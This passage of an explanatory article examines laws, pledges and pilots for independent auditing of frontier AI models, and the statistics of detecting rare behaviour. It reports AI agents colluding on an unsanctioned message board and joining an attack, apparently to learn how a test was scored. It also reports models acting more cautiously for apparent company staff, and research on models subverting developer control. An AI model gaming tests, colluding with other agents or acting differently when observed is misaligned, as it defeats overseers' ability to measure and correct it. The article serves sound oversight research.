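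The company may also make the auditor work on its premises and forbid note-taking and copying. Such rules would make it hard to analyse thousands of transcripts. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. The report has to describe the auditor's methods, so it may reveal how many queries the auditor sent, if any.

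Neither California nor New York requires independent audits, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). An earlier version of California's law would have required annual audits from 2030, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). New York's RAISE Act also began with an audit requirement, but MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final law omits it.

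New York and California both kept a duty to disclose. The text from the New York State Senate (2026) requires large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and, before releasing a new model, to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved. California has a similar rule, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. A developer could apparently comply by reporting that it gave an evaluator one afternoon with the public chatbot.

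The European Union has much more detailed terms in its code of practice for general-purpose AI models (European Commission, 2025), which applies only to companies that sign it. These companies agree to have independent evaluators test any model that poses systemic risks, such as helping people build weapons or escaping human control. A company can skip this testing if the model is no riskier than one that has already passed a full assessment, or if the company searches early and still can't find a qualified evaluator.

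Under the code, evaluators get "adequate access" to the model, which includes activations, gradients, logits, chains of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards, all "as appropriate". An evaluator who received everything on this list could run most of the tests for which Casper and colleagues want white-box access. However, "as appropriate" lets a company withhold some of it, and the code also directs companies to consider the security risks of deeper access.

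The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. It names "large enough sample sizes" as one way to show that results are valid, but gives no number. Companies also promise not to store or analyse an evaluator's queries or the model's answers without the evaluator's permission, so without it they can't keep the logs that could expose an attempt to copy the model.

### What developers have offered

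GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* explains that outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol this way in June. OpenAI gave it interface access to the finished model, a "railfree" version and the raw chain of thought. Charnock and colleagues would call this black-box access with some of the most useful extras. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report before publication.

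Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of the finished model come too late. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, points out that the break-in at Hugging Face arose much earlier in development. Some risks also depend on the company as much as on the model. For example, auditors can't learn whether a company's monitoring covers every place where it runs the model from any number of queries to the finished chatbot.

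Developers seemed to accept this argument in September 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams and the right to publish their findings. Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* reports that Anthropic could still redact security-sensitive, legally privileged or proprietary information, but could not redact findings merely because they were unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee level" access.

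The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluators, responded on 18 September with a public letter whose signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the signatories asked for access to the same systems, data, tools and spaces as a company's internal assessors. They also asked for access to the board, freedom to publish, protection from retaliation and several evaluators with different specialities at each company.

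People Krywko interviewed gave reasons to doubt that even this would be enough. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, argues that auditors mainly need to talk to staff, because a million documents are no more use to them than none. He also worries that auditors who share an office with employees will befriend them and find it harder to criticise the company. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards expects disputes over redactions to be political and commercial, not technical.

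Models may also respond differently to auditors. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found in August that leading models adapted their behaviour to who the user appeared to be. The effects were small on average, but answers tended to be more cautious when the user appeared to work for an AI company. An auditor who tests a chatbot from inside the company could therefore measure a lower rate of dangerous advice than patients receive. Chiodo proposes sampling the model in conditions that do not look like a test. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that such sampling finds problems only after they occur.

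Six companies (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) signed an accord with the White House in September and agreed in December to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to adopt minimum internal standards for their technical safety controls, so an auditor may start work a month before there are any standards to check. The published list of commitments does not specify what the auditor may see.

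### OpenAI's embedded assessors

OpenAI has gone further than the accord requires by inviting four organisations to work inside the company. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published on 16 November 2026, names them as Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. They are to examine the alignment of OpenAI's models and the company's safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI's protocols include a secure on-site environment, a way to resolve disputes, cooling-off periods for assessors and a period for responsible disclosure. In September, Constantin (2026) had reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wanted time to fix problems before assessors published them.

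The arrangements differ in length and purpose. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff have six weeks to review OpenAI's own alignment tests and judge how well they capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six with four months to answer four questions about whether models try to subvert their developer's control:

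1. Does training give models an incentive to do so?
2. Can tests bring the behaviour out?
3. Does it happen when OpenAI uses its models internally?
4. Would the models' reasoning reveal it?

The team needs training records and earlier versions of the model to learn what training encourages. It needs a fair sample of what models do for OpenAI's staff to find out whether subversion happens in internal use. OpenAI promised access to selected models and training checkpoints, relevant training data, test results, monitoring systems, flagged behaviour, and researchers who could explain the context. It also promised the tools and computing power for independent tests.

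By early December, Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of the assessment. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, quotes Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, as writing that OpenAI had reduced it to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give. He added that the company was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks were ongoing.

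If Meinke is right, Apollo could investigate part of its question about training, for one model, but could not find out what happens in internal use. Nightingale, a non-profit safety group, judged the access too narrow to assess the claims Apollo was supposed to check. Chen's reference to "initial access" suggests that OpenAI may widen the access later. The agreement lets Apollo publicly explain the limits of its work, so readers of its reports should be able to tell which questions it could not investigate.

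NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) had already described the pilot as much more restrictive than Altman's promise. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors and notes that nobody forced OpenAI to invite them, but concludes that they do not have employee-level access. OpenAI presented the pilot as fulfilling the White House accord, and Mowshowitz considers this plausible because the accord asks for much less.

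### An investigation without queries

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in shows what outsiders can learn inside a company without being able to query the model. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices working on an agreed set of questions. METR reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Those agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

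Records are better evidence of what happened than new queries, because the same agents might behave differently on another day. But records of one incident can't show how often it would happen again. In this incident, 58% of the agents joined the attack, but they had influenced one another, so the incident is closer to one observation than to 1,200 independent ones. To estimate how often such a group would attack, an auditor would have to repeat the whole exercise with separate groups. Even 30 repetitions without an attack would show only that the rate is probably below one in ten.

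METR's team could not query the main model involved, which also made the researchers' explanation of the motive harder to check. An auditor with query access could tell new groups of agents exactly how the test works and see whether fewer of them try to break out.

Auditors can estimate how often a model acts dangerously from records drawn at random from a large number of separate conversations. The records come from real use, so auditors do not have to guess what people ask. A list of flagged behaviour, such as the one OpenAI promised Apollo, contains only what the monitoring system caught. It would look much the same whether the system missed a tenth of dangerous actions or nine tenths. To measure what the system misses, auditors need a random sample of the records it did not flag. If a sample of 3,000 contains nothing dangerous, the rate among all unflagged records is probably below one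 in 1,000.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that assessors try to verify or disprove a developer's specific safety claims, which would help determine what access they need. Assessors would need a list of the places where models run to check a claim that monitoring covers all internal use, and a sample to check a claim that it catches 99% of dangerous actions. Neither can establish that a model has no hidden trigger.

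### How rare a behaviour an audit could detect

An auditor who collects n independent replies has a 95% chance of seeing a given behaviour at least once if the model produces it at a rate of about 3/n or higher. The table applies this to three published tests.

| Test | Replies or transcripts | Rarest behaviour with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.5 on respiratory illness | 150 | 1 in 50 |
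| Automated search for saboteurs among five versions of Claude | About 2,100 | At best 1 in 700 |
| Angell and colleagues' test of open models, for each harmful request | 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 |

The medical test could easily have missed an error that affects one patient in 1,000. The figure for Claude is a best case, because the 2,100 transcripts came from only about 700 starting instructions and covered several models. If transcripts with the same starting instruction always turned out alike, the limit would be about 1 in 230 even for a single model. A search that targets suspicious behaviour can find rarer behaviour than these figures suggest, but its results can't be used to estimate how often that behaviour occurs.

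Laws and agreements specify working time more often than a number of queries. Converting that time into a detectable rate requires assuming a query speed. The next table uses the 20 business days in the European code, a team the size of Apollo's, and eight-hour days except for the agents.

| Assumed work | Replies or tasks | Rarest behaviour with a 95% chance of appearing |
|---|---|---|
| One person reads a reply a minute for 20 days | 9,600 | 1 in 3,200 |
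| Six people read a reply a minute for four months | About 245,000 | About 1 in 80,000 |
| 100 agents do one-hour tasks around the clock for four weeks | 67,200 | 1 in 22,000 |
| A program sends five short queries a second for 20 days | 2.9 million | About 1 in a million |

Twenty days is therefore enough to collect evidence about quite rare chatbot replies, if the developer allows millions of queries and a program can judge the answers reliably. Testing agents takes longer, because each task yields only one observation of whether the agent broke the rules. If a task used 100,000 tokens at $10 per million, the 67,200 tasks would cost about $67,000. The auditor would still probably miss a behaviour that occurs in one task in 100,000, although it would occur about ten times a day at a company that ran a million tasks daily.

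The Illinois law, the European code and the White House commitments do not set a minimum number of queries. Krywko reports that no standard yet defines a rigorous audit. State governments may change this. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* describes two California laws passed in 2026. SB 813 sets up working groups to write standards for auditors, and AB 1405 creates a public register and bars unregistered auditors from offering or conducting AI audits. Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

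A single query budget for all audits would be a poor standard. With 738 queries, auditors could estimate a refusal rate to within five percentage points but would have only about a 52% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in 1,000 replies. The California working groups could instead ask auditors to report the lowest rate at which they had a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour, the number of queries they used, and the source of the inputs. A hospital choosing a chatbot could then compare that rate with the number of patients it expects to serve.
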